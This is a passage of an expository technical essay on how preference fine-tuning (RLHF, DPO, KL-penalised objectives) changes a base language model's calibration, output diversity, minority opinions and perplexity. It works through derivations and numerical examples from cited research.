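# What preference fine-tuning removes from a language model's pretrained distribution

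## Pretraining, preference fine-tuning and the four losses

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers build one in two phases, pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, they adjust the network to predict a very large body of text, most of it human writing. This produces a base model, which can continue any kind of text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. Preference fine-tuning is the part that moves the model towards responses human raters prefer, and it did much to turn language models into usable assistants.

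Researchers who compare base models with tuned (post-trained) models have reported four losses. Tuned models' confidence matches their accuracy less closely, their responses to the same prompt are more alike, they express minority opinions less often, and they predict ordinary text less well. Some of these changes may result from how preference fine-tuning works, and others from the choice of raters, examples or settings. To tell these apart, we need some idea of what the base model's probabilities contain and what each later step does to them.

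### What a base model's distribution contains

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate next-token prediction with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the opening and runs the model again on the longer text. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a complete response, so the model also defines a distribution over whole responses to a prompt. This distribution is usually written π, and π(y) is the probability of the response y.

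Pretraining uses the log loss. For each token of the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is zero for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Suppose that, among texts with a certain opening, 70% continue with one word and 30% with another. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. If it gives the more common word 0.9 instead, the average rises to 0.76, and at 0.99 it rises to 1.39, because the loss is then very large each time the rarer word appears. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard general result that the expected log loss is lowest if and only if the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Statisticians call a loss with this property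 proper.

This kind of training builds uncertainty into the model's probabilities. When the context does not settle what comes next, as with an obscure date, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving each candidate a probability that matches how likely it is. This preserves variety, because when a story could continue in a hundred ways, expected loss is lowest if all hundred keep some probability. It also preserves disagreement, because a model that gave the minority side of a disputed question almost no probability would incur a large loss on every training text from that side.

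However, pretraining matches the model to text, so someone who posts every day counts for more than someone who never posts. A real model also does not reach the lowest possible loss, so the match is only approximate. The base model is the natural starting point for measuring what later training removes, but it does not accurately represent human opinion.

### Supervised fine-tuning and comparison data

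The best-known recipe for preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such examples. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the log loss of pretraining and changes only the text. The model still learns a distribution, but it is now the much narrower distribution of what a few dozen people write when they follow instructions for answering customers, rather than that of the web.

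In newer pipelines the examples may come from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes how the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model family, was trained. It went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked responses from two other models, then preference fine-tuning on about 200,000 pairs of responses, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts with rewards that a program can check. Any of these stages could have produced a difference between such a model and its base model.

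After SFT, developers collect comparisons. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs with a winner and a loser. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers saw two responses at each step of a conversation and picked the more helpful one. In a separate task, meant to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a verdict. Ouyang and colleagues report that the InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, and the verdicts alone are not enough to separate the two.

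### The Bradley–Terry reward model

Developers next fit a reward model to the comparisons. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a given prompt and response. The link between rewards and human choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

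P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters, and adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as the two responses. If raters choose coffee half the time, the two rewards are equal. If they choose it 70% of the time, coffee's reward is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and at 90% the difference is about 2.2. A well-fitted reward model can therefore represent the proportion of raters' choices that went to each response, but it does not record which rater made which choice.

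Fitting r minimises −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), averaged over all pairs in which a rater chose A over B. This is the same log loss as before, applied to the raters' choices instead of to text.

### The KL-penalised objective

In the last step developers train the language model itself to obtain high rewards. They look for the distribution π that maximises

E r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

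Here E is the average over prompts and over responses y that the model π itself generates. The reference model π_ref is normally the SFT model, which is also where this training starts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the reference, and a larger β penalizes this movement more. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), for example, set β to 0.05 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*.

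*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from settling on a single high-reward answer. How well it does the second depends on an asymmetry in the formula, which penalizes dropping a rare response much less than promoting one. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 95% of the time and tea 5%. A tuned model that never suggests tea has a KL divergence of log(1/0.95), about 0.05, while one that always suggests tea has a divergence of log 20, about 3.0.

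Developers use reinforcement learning to optimise this objective because generating a response involves discrete random choices, which rule out ordinary differentiation. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the penalty is subtracted from each score. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers that of the others. For their InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues also added a third, separately weighted term to the objective, the log-probability of pretraining text, to counter a drop in performance on public language benchmarks.

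Developers' use of the KL penalty has varied. Lambert recounts in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that the first RLHF work on language models kept adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target, and that later practice moved to a small constant β. Many recipes for training reasoning and tool use now have no KL penalty. These recipes mostly take their rewards from checkable answers rather than from a model of human preferences. The label "reinforcement learning" therefore does not identify which objective a developer optimised.

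### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It starts from the known solution of the penalised objective, in which each response's probability is its reference probability times exp(r(y)/β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving that equation for the reward gives

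r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + a term that is the same for every response to the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so the common term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. For a pair in which the rater chose A over B, it is

−log σ( β log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − β log( π(B) / π_ref(B) ) ).

Training lowers this loss by raising A's probability relative to B's, each measured against the reference model. Pairs that the current model ranks wrongly get more weight. DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF because it can use an existing dataset of comparisons and doesn't require sampling from the model during training. The equivalence with RLHF holds at the exact optimum, assuming the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters. In practice, a DPO run and an RLHF run on the same comparisons can produce different models.

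### Measuring the four losses

*Calibration.* A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The confidence may be the probability that the model gives to its answer, or a percentage that it writes out in words, and the two need not agree. Guo and colleagues measure the mismatch by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

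ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0.20. If these are its only answers, the ECE is also 0.20. Adding 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right, lowers the ECE to 0.10. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

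*Output diversity.* To measure variety, researchers draw several responses to the same prompt and compare them. They can compare wording by counting the distinct runs of one to five words, with a correction because longer texts repeat themselves more. To compare meaning, they convert each response into a vector, using a network trained to give similar sentences similar vectors, and take one minus the average similarity. Kirk and colleagues use both methods and a third, which uses a classifier to estimate how often the responses contradict or imply one another. They also measure variety across prompts separately, since a model could give every user the same kind of text whatever the question.

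A set of responses can score high on diversity of wording and low on diversity of meaning, as when ten differently worded sentences all recommend coffee. *NoveltyBench* (2025) uses a more practical criterion, counting two responses as different if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. A classifier trained on such human judgements groups equivalent responses, and the score is the number of groups.

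All these numbers depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a program's random draws favor the most likely tokens. Higher temperatures produce more varied draws. The numbers also depend on quality, since some variety consists of mistakes that few people would want to keep. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also compute diversity among correct answers only, on tasks where a program can check the answers.

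*Minority views.* Opinion surveys provide a human distribution to compare with a model's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For each question, they took the model's probabilities for the answer letters, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They then computed the 1-Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the survey's. This is the minimum movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted as the amount moved times the number of steps it moves along the answer scale. Dividing this distance by the largest possible distance and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1.

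The score depends on how many steps apart the answers are on the scale. If every respondent answers "A great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "A fair amount" scores 0.67 and one that always answers "Not at all" scores 0. But this kind of average can hide the loss of a minority's answer. If 80% of people choose the first option and 20% the second, a model that always chooses the first still scores 0.93. This extreme outcome, in which the response that a minority of raters prefers vanishes almost completely, is called preference collapse.

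*Text prediction.* Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token on a given text, which puts the pretraining objective on a more readable scale. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Comparing a base model with a tuned one is fair only if both split the text into the same tokens, and the text should come from outside the training data. Perplexity is the broadest of the four measures, since a large change anywhere in the distribution will affect it on some text, but it doesn't show whether the change concerns facts, style or opinions.

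### Three senses of "lost"

Some of the changes these measures detect are deliberate. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want the model to contain the fact that the belief is common, but they do not want it to assert the belief in half of its answers. They want to change the model's output while keeping what it has learned, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the model has lost information.

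In the mildest sense, information is lost when the model no longer produces it by default. For example, the model might give the same reply every time it is asked to suggest a drink or give a view on gun control. Most measurements of diversity and opinion test for this kind of loss, using a plain question with no further instruction.

A stronger claim is that the model no longer produces the information on request. Researchers can test this by changing the prompt or the sampling but not the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A user might ask for ten different suggestions, for a probability, or for the answer of a particular group. The ability to take up a named perspective is called steerability. Santurkar and colleagues test it by giving the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, by adding a short biographical statement, and by instructing the model to pretend to be,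 say, a Democrat. Karouzos and colleagues run a related test by switching off the reasoning text that some models generate before an answer. If variety came back, that would mean the output format had been suppressing it; otherwise, they attribute the loss to the weights.

A loss located in the weights may still be reversible. In the strongest sense of loss, the information can no longer be recovered from the weights by any means, including analysis of the network's internal activity and further training. Information lost in this sense is also unavailable on request and by default, but information unavailable in those ways may still be recoverable. Further training is a tricky test because it can put back information that was no longer there. A method counts as recovery only if it yields more information than it supplies. A few dozen examples that restore calibration on thousands of unrelated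 questions would be persuasive evidence of recovery, but a second round of pretraining would not.

### When a loss is intrinsic

A loss is intrinsic to a training objective if it is present at the exact optimum of that objective, regardless of the data or optimiser. One way to test for this is to assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that reproduces the raters' choices without error, a network that can represent any distribution, and an optimiser that always finds the best one, and then check whether the loss remains.

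Xiao and colleagues give an example in which 51% of raters prefer one response, 49% prefer the other, and the reward model captures this split perfectly. The rewards then differ by only 0.04, but if developers maximise reward with no penalty, the optimal distribution gives the first response every time. Different raters could change which response wins, but one response would still get all the probability unless the raters were exactly tied. Stopping training early would leave the losing response some probability, but only because the model had not yet reached the optimum. With the KL penalty, the probabilities depend on β and the reference model, so finding them takes a separate calculation.

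"Whatever the data" has a small exception. If raters are indifferent between all responses, every reward is equal and the penalised optimum is the reference model, so nothing is lost. The test therefore applies only to data in which raters prefer some responses to others. An intrinsic loss can also be small when β is large, because the optimum then stays close to the reference model. The penalty is measured against the reference model rather than the base model, so the preference objective does not cover anything SFT has already removed.

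Casper, Davies and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They call a problem fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF, and tractable otherwise, though they admit that the distinction is not sharp. Tying the test to one written objective makes it more precise but also narrower. Changing the penalty changes the objective, even if most people would still call the result RLHF, so a loss can be intrinsic to the standard objective and still be easy to avoid.

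Rater selection is the obvious example of a cause that fails the test. If a model reflects the views of the 40 contractors who judged its responses, a broader panel would give a different result under the same objective. An experiment like this can refute a claim of intrinsic loss if the run comes close to the optimum of the same objective and does not show the loss. Establishing such a claim takes a derivation, because no number of runs covers every dataset and optimiser.

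## Theory: what the reward objective does to the reference distribution

### Reward without a penalty

In the 51:49 example, maximising reward without a penalty gave the majority's response all the probability. The same happens whenever a single response has the highest reward. Expected reward is an average weighted by the model's own probabilities, so it reaches its maximum only when every response with a lower reward has zero probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that even trying every possible response during training would not prevent it.

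If several responses tie for the top, any division of the probability among them is optimal, and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what exact gradient steps do in a simplified model where every response has its own adjustable score. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of responses i and j changes at the rate

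p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where p is a response's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose two correct responses have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a reward of 1, while a wrong one has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct responses have an advantage of 0.2. The products are 0.10 and 0.06, and the likelier response pulls ahead even though the two have the same reward. The drift slows as the wrong response disappears, because the advantages shrink towards zero, but nothing in the objective reverses it.

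### The penalised optimum

With the KL penalty, the optimum is a full distribution. To find it, write out the KL divergence and collect everything under one average:

E r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · E[ r(y)/β + log π_ref(y) − log π(y) ].

The first two terms in the bracket are the logarithm of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). These products do not add up to 1 over all responses, so call their sum Z and divide by it:

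π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this back turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore has exactly one maximiser, π\*, which is the reference distribution times exp(reward/β), divided by Z. DPO starts from this solution.

Z is awkward to compute because it sums over every possible text, but it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared:

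π\*(A) / π\*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ).

If the reward model fits the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly and a share p of raters choose A over B, then exp(r(A) − r(B)) equals the raters' odds, p/(1 − p). At the optimum, the fine-tuned model's odds of producing A rather than B are the reference model's odds multiplied by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

### Worked numbers

If a reference model gives A and B equal probability and raters prefer A 80:20, the tuned model also splits 80:20 at β = 1, where the exponent is 1. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so the raters' odds of 4 to 1 become about a million to one, and the model produces A 99.9999% of the time. A 51:49 preference becomes about 60:40 at β = 0.1 and 98:2 at β = 0.01.

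The table gives the probability of A at the optimum for several combinations, including reference models that already lean one way.

| Raters choosing A | Reference probability of A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 51% | 90% | 90% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 51% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 70% | 50% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.9999% |
| 70% | 90% | 95% | 99.998% | over 99.9999% |
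| 70% | 10% | 21% | 99.8% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The right-hand columns are the realistic ones. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β for RLHF and DPO as 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The paper predicts that this will remove most of the variety even in choices raters hardly care about, such as between two synonyms. That is a fair prediction near β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 a 51:49 preference still leaves the less popular synonym with 40% of the probability.

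Slocum and colleagues also expect the optimum to be badly calibrated. Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and 70% of raters choose the first. At β = 0.1, the model's probability for the first answer rises to 99.99%, which is well calibrated only if such answers are almost always right.

β has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and β = 1 reproduces the raters' proportions only because the Bradley–Terry fit expresses rewards as log-odds. Xiao and colleagues note that real reward models tend to overfit their comparisons. An overfitted model can exaggerate the differences between responses, and a larger β would then partly correct for it. Rewards for checkable answers, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, do not come from a Bradley–Terry fit, so no value of β stands for proportionality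 there. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, if the reference model rated them equally.

### The bias from the reference model

At β = 1, the tuned model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, and 70% of raters prefer coffee. The odds are 9 × 7/3 = 21 to 1, so the tuned model suggests coffee about 95% of the time, more than either the reference model or the raters favoured it. If the reference model had instead suggested tea 90% of the time, the tuned model would suggest coffee only about 21% of the time, even though most raters prefer it.

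The multiplication can make the output more varied as well as narrower. If the reference model answers "coffee" over "tea" 90:10 and raters prefer tea 90:10, the optimum at β = 1 is an even split. The output narrows to the highest-reward response regardless of the reference model only when β is small enough.

Xiao and colleagues call the discrepancy between the raters' proportions and the optimum an algorithmic bias. Its extreme form is preference collapse. If the reference model gives one of two responses zero probability, so does the optimum, whatever the raters prefer. If the reference probability is tiny but not zero, the optimum's probability is also close to zero unless the reward difference is large compared with β. The bias persists under the assumptions of the test for an intrinsic loss, which include a perfect reward model. Better data therefore cannot remove it, and stopping early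 can only reduce it.

Xiao and colleagues checked how often the extreme case arises by drawing two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and comparing their probabilities. For many prompts, one response had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is the cause, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of about one half, a response that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely.

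That makes the measurement weak evidence about opinions. A long recommendation of tea can be far less likely than a short recommendation of coffee even if the model recommends the two drinks equally often, because the probability of recommending tea is spread over many more wordings. If every wording that recommends the same drink has the same reward, the odds formula applies to the total probability of each drink, and the relevant reference odds are those between the drinks. In practice, rewards also vary with wording. At β = 0.01, a reward difference of 0.05 between two phrasings multiplies their odds by about 150, so the formula predicts a loss of variety in style even where raters agree on substance.

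### Other divergences

One might hope to avoid the problem by measuring distance from the reference model differently. Xiao and colleagues consider the whole family of f-divergences, which average some convex function f of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference model's responses. The optimum then has the form

π(y) = π_ref(y) · g( (r(y) − λ)/β ),

where g is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Their own version leaves out λ, but the argument survives its return.) The reference probability remains a factor, so its bias remains. Other divergences even add a new distortion. With an even reference model and β = 1, only an exponential g reproduces the raters' proportions, and an exponential g means the usual KL penalty.

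GX-Chen and colleagues examine the forward KL, which people often recommend for preserving variety. It swaps the two distributions in the standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is known as the reverse KL. Textbooks call minimising the reverse KL mode-seeking, because the result settles on one peak of the target, and minimising the forward KL mass-covering. That description fits cases where no perfect match exists, such as a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks. A large language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, so both divergences reach zero at the same distribution. Variety therefore depends on whether the target itself has several peaks. In penalised training, the penalty and its weight β, the rewards and the reference model together determine that target.

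With a forward KL penalty the optimum is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, normally just above the highest reward. When β is small, Λ lies very close to the top reward, so the top response has a denominator near zero and takes most of the probability. Both penalties can thus specify a concentrated target. They do so at very different rates, however. For an 80:20 preference, an even reference model and β = 0.1, the forward penalty leaves the minority response 3.5%, against 0.0001% for the reverse penalty, and at β = 0.01 it still leaves 0.4%. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on β and on the relative size of rewards and reference probabilities, and much less on the type of KL. In this example the type makes a large difference to the minority, although the same β need not amount to equally strict regularisation in the two formulas.

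The forward penalty also allows an exception to preference collapse. If the best response has zero probability under the reference model, the forward-KL optimum can still give it some probability, because the penalty does not count probability placed on such responses.

### Equally rewarded answers

When two responses have the same reward, the exponential factor in the odds formula is 1, so the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between them at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues stress this case because it is the normal one for checkable answers, where every correct solution earns the same reward. Suppose a reference model solves a maths problem by a common method 45% of the time and by a rare method 5% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. At β = 0.1, the wrong answers almost vanish and the two methods end up at about 90% and 10%. Weakening or strengthening the penalty would not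 change the 9-to-1 odds between the methods. The forward penalty also preserves the odds between responses with equal rewards.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of the objective because an ideal solver would use both methods often. Relative to the reference model, though, the objective has removed nothing from the correct answers. The reference model already had the imbalance, and the rare method's overall share has doubled.

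When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, there is one value of β at which two responses come out equally likely:

β = (r(B) − r(A)) / log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ).

In a small simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave a familiar response region a reward of 0.75 and a less familiar one a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the model's preference would switch at β = 0.132, and the trained model's preference did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. Their proposed remedy, MARA, adjusts the rewards of good responses so that this equality holds for all of them.

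### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues start from the same optimum but view the penalty much more favourably. They treat π\* as a Bayesian posterior, which is a prior distribution multiplied by how well each possibility fits the evidence, then rescaled. The reference model is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) represents the evidence, which is the supposition that a response is good by the standard of the reward. Training with a KL penalty then approximates the posterior by reducing KL(π ‖ π\*), a technique called variational inference. On this account, the penalty preserves the fluency and variety of the original model.

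They support this by comparing methods. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty degenerates. Generative Distributional Control, which fits a model to a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to reinforcement learning with the penalty. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that maximising reward contributes little.

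A posterior can still be narrow. At β = 0.1 the evidence enters with an exponent of 10, as if ten independent sources had reported the same thing, and at β = 0.01 as if a hundred had. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly notes that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to taking the reward as absolute truth. Counting one survey of raters a hundred times adds no evidence, so the resulting near-certainty about what people prefer has no Bayesian justification.

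Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Korbak and colleagues compare the optimum with unpenalised training, which gives the minority response a probability of zero. Xiao, Slocum and their colleagues compare it with the raters' proportions. In the 80:20 example at β = 0.1, the optimum gives the minority response a one-in-a-million chance, which is above zero but far below 20%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse if the reference model gives every option some probability. The proof is sound, but it defines collapse as probabilities of zero, so a one-in-a-million chance does not count as collapse.

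### Splitting the penalty

The remaining question is which part of the objective narrows the output. The KL penalty consists of two parts that work in different directions:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E log π_ref(y).

H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model, −E log π(y). It is highest when all responses are equally likely, so it always favours spread. The other term, a negative cross-entropy, is the average log-probability of the tuned model's responses under the reference model. It is highest when the tuned model always produces the reference model's single most likely response, so it favours concentration on high-probability text.

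In the standard objective both parts have the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, α, and leave β on the cross-entropy. The derivation of the penalised optimum goes through as before, and the result is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y)/α ),

where ∝ means equal up to rescaling. The entropy weight α determines how strongly the raters' odds are amplified, and the ratio β/α determines how much of the reference model's bias carries over. Setting α = β recovers the usual formula, in which the exponent on the reference model is 1 whatever the value of β.

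With an even reference model, the cross-entropy term is constant and has no effect, so the jump from 80% to 99.9999% comes from the reward, which the entropy term is too weak to balance. The entropy half of the KL penalty is the only thing opposing this collapse, as Korbak and colleagues say, although Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the penalty. The bias that Xiao and colleagues identify at β = 1 comes entirely from the cross-entropy half, because the entropy term there has exactly the weight needed to reproduce the raters' proportions.

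No single coefficient can fix both problems. For an 80:20 preference and a 90:10 reference model, the standard objective gives the majority response a probability of 97% at β = 1 and more than 99.9999% at β = 0.1. With separate coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.1, the probability is 83%. Slocum and colleagues say that α = 1 restores proportional representation, but this is exactly true only if the reference model favors neither response or its weight, β, is zero.

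Removing the reference model altogether would cause a different problem, because an entropy term favours gibberish as much as sensible text, and the vast majority of possible token sequences are gibberish. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the extremes for the exponent on the reference model. At zero, the reference distribution becomes uniform and has no influence. As the exponent grows without limit, the output approaches the reference model's most likely response. A negative exponent favours text that is unlikely under the reference model. With Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues look for a useful middle setting, while the basic form of Xiao and colleagues' preference matching drops the reference term.

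### Recovering the reference distribution from the optimum

An optimum that gives a response one chance in a million has changed the model's behaviour drastically, but it has not necessarily destroyed information. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, the formula for the optimum "can be read in reverse". DPO uses the reverse reading to get the reward from the tuned model and the reference model. The same equation also gives the reference model from the tuned model and the reward:

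π_ref(y) = Z · π\*(y) · exp( −r(y)/β ).

If the rewards are finite and known, every exponential factor is a known positive number, so dividing each response's probability by its factor recovers the reference distribution. The constant Z follows from the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Two different reference models therefore cannot produce the same optimum under the same reward. In the 80:20 example at β = 0.1, multiplying the minority response's odds by 4¹⁰ restores the even split exactly. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes penalised reinforcement learning as preserving the base policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward.

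By contrast, maximising reward without a penalty cannot be inverted. Once the losing responses have zero probability, many different starting models would lead to the same end point. Infinite rewards, such as a strict ban that sets the probability of some responses to zero, likewise make the original probabilities of the banned responses unrecoverable.

At the exact optimum of the penalised objective, the reference model's uncertainty, variety and minority answers remain in the probabilities. Reversing the preference step would not restore anything SFT had already removed.

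### Why the inverse is of little practical help

The inverse magnifies errors in the reward. At β = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the reward difference between two responses changes the estimated ratio of their reference probabilities by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Few reward models are accurate to within 0.1, and outsiders rarely have the reward model that a developer used.

Rare responses are also hard to observe. It takes a million samples on average to see a one-in-a-million response once. Reading the probabilities directly avoids sampling, but the standard 32-bit number format loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, and the 10⁴³-to-1 ratio at β = 0.001 lies beyond that. Programs can represent such ratios by storing logarithms instead. This only helps if training has set the tiny probability to the value in the formula, and a real run has little opportunity to do so.

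Reinforcement learning typically samples only a small group of responses for each prompt. A response with a probability of 1% is missing from a group of 16 about 85% of the time. *F-GRPO* (2026) shows that groups of intermediate size are the most likely to miss a rare correct answer and still update the model, which then learns from the common answers alone. Very small groups often contain only good or only bad responses and so cause no update, while very large groups usually include the rare answer. *MInTRL* (2026) describes the overall effect as training on a reward cut off outside the sampled responses.

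This makes the inverse formula unreliable for rare responses, where it would be most useful. Suppose a rare response has a low reward but was never sampled during training. Its probability has changed only because the probabilities of other responses changed. The formula would still multiply it by an enormous factor, to undo a reduction that never happened.

Sampling noise can also create an imbalance that neither the reward nor the reference model contains. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) simulated two sets of 20 responses each, with identical rewards and starting probabilities. With unlimited samples, the two sets would have stayed equally likely. In 50 runs for each group size of 8, 16 and 32, their probabilities drifted apart, generally faster with smaller groups, and a set that had become rare seldom recovered.

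GX-Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output a random number, with the same reward for "1" and "2". Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single number, mostly "1", which the base model already favoured. The exact optimum would have kept the base model's odds between the two. Unless those odds were already extreme, the collapse must have come from the training process, and knowing the reward would not help to reverse it. DPO avoids this problem because it trains on a fixed set of comparisons, but its loss also depends only on the responses in that set.

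Finally, the formula assumes that the probability of each response to each prompt can be adjusted independently. A model produces all its probabilities from one shared set of weights, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior may lie outside what those weights can represent. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) formalizes this limitation. Each setting of the weights corresponds to one implicit reward function, β log(π/π_ref), and a model with limited parameters can represent only a small part of all possible reward functions. If the true reward is not among them, the trained model is not the reference distribution times exp(reward/β), so dividing by that factor does not recover the reference distribution. Because the weights are shared, training also changes responses to prompts for which nobody collected comparisons. Training on preferences about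 tone may make a model more confident about dates, and no one has measured a reward for dates that could be divided out.

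## Theory: what next-token loss and a single preference score each record

### Why log loss leads to calibration

The log loss is proper, so a model that reached the lowest possible loss would be calibrated. Real models never reach it, so properness alone doesn't explain why a base model should be calibrated. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) assumed only that no simple adjustment of the model's predictions would lower its loss by much. They proved that a predictor meeting this weaker condition is close to calibrated, and that nearly calibrated predictors nearly meet it.

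Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the idea to models that answer in free text. They grouped responses by meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer, and added up the probabilities in each group. The model's confidence is the total for its most likely answer.

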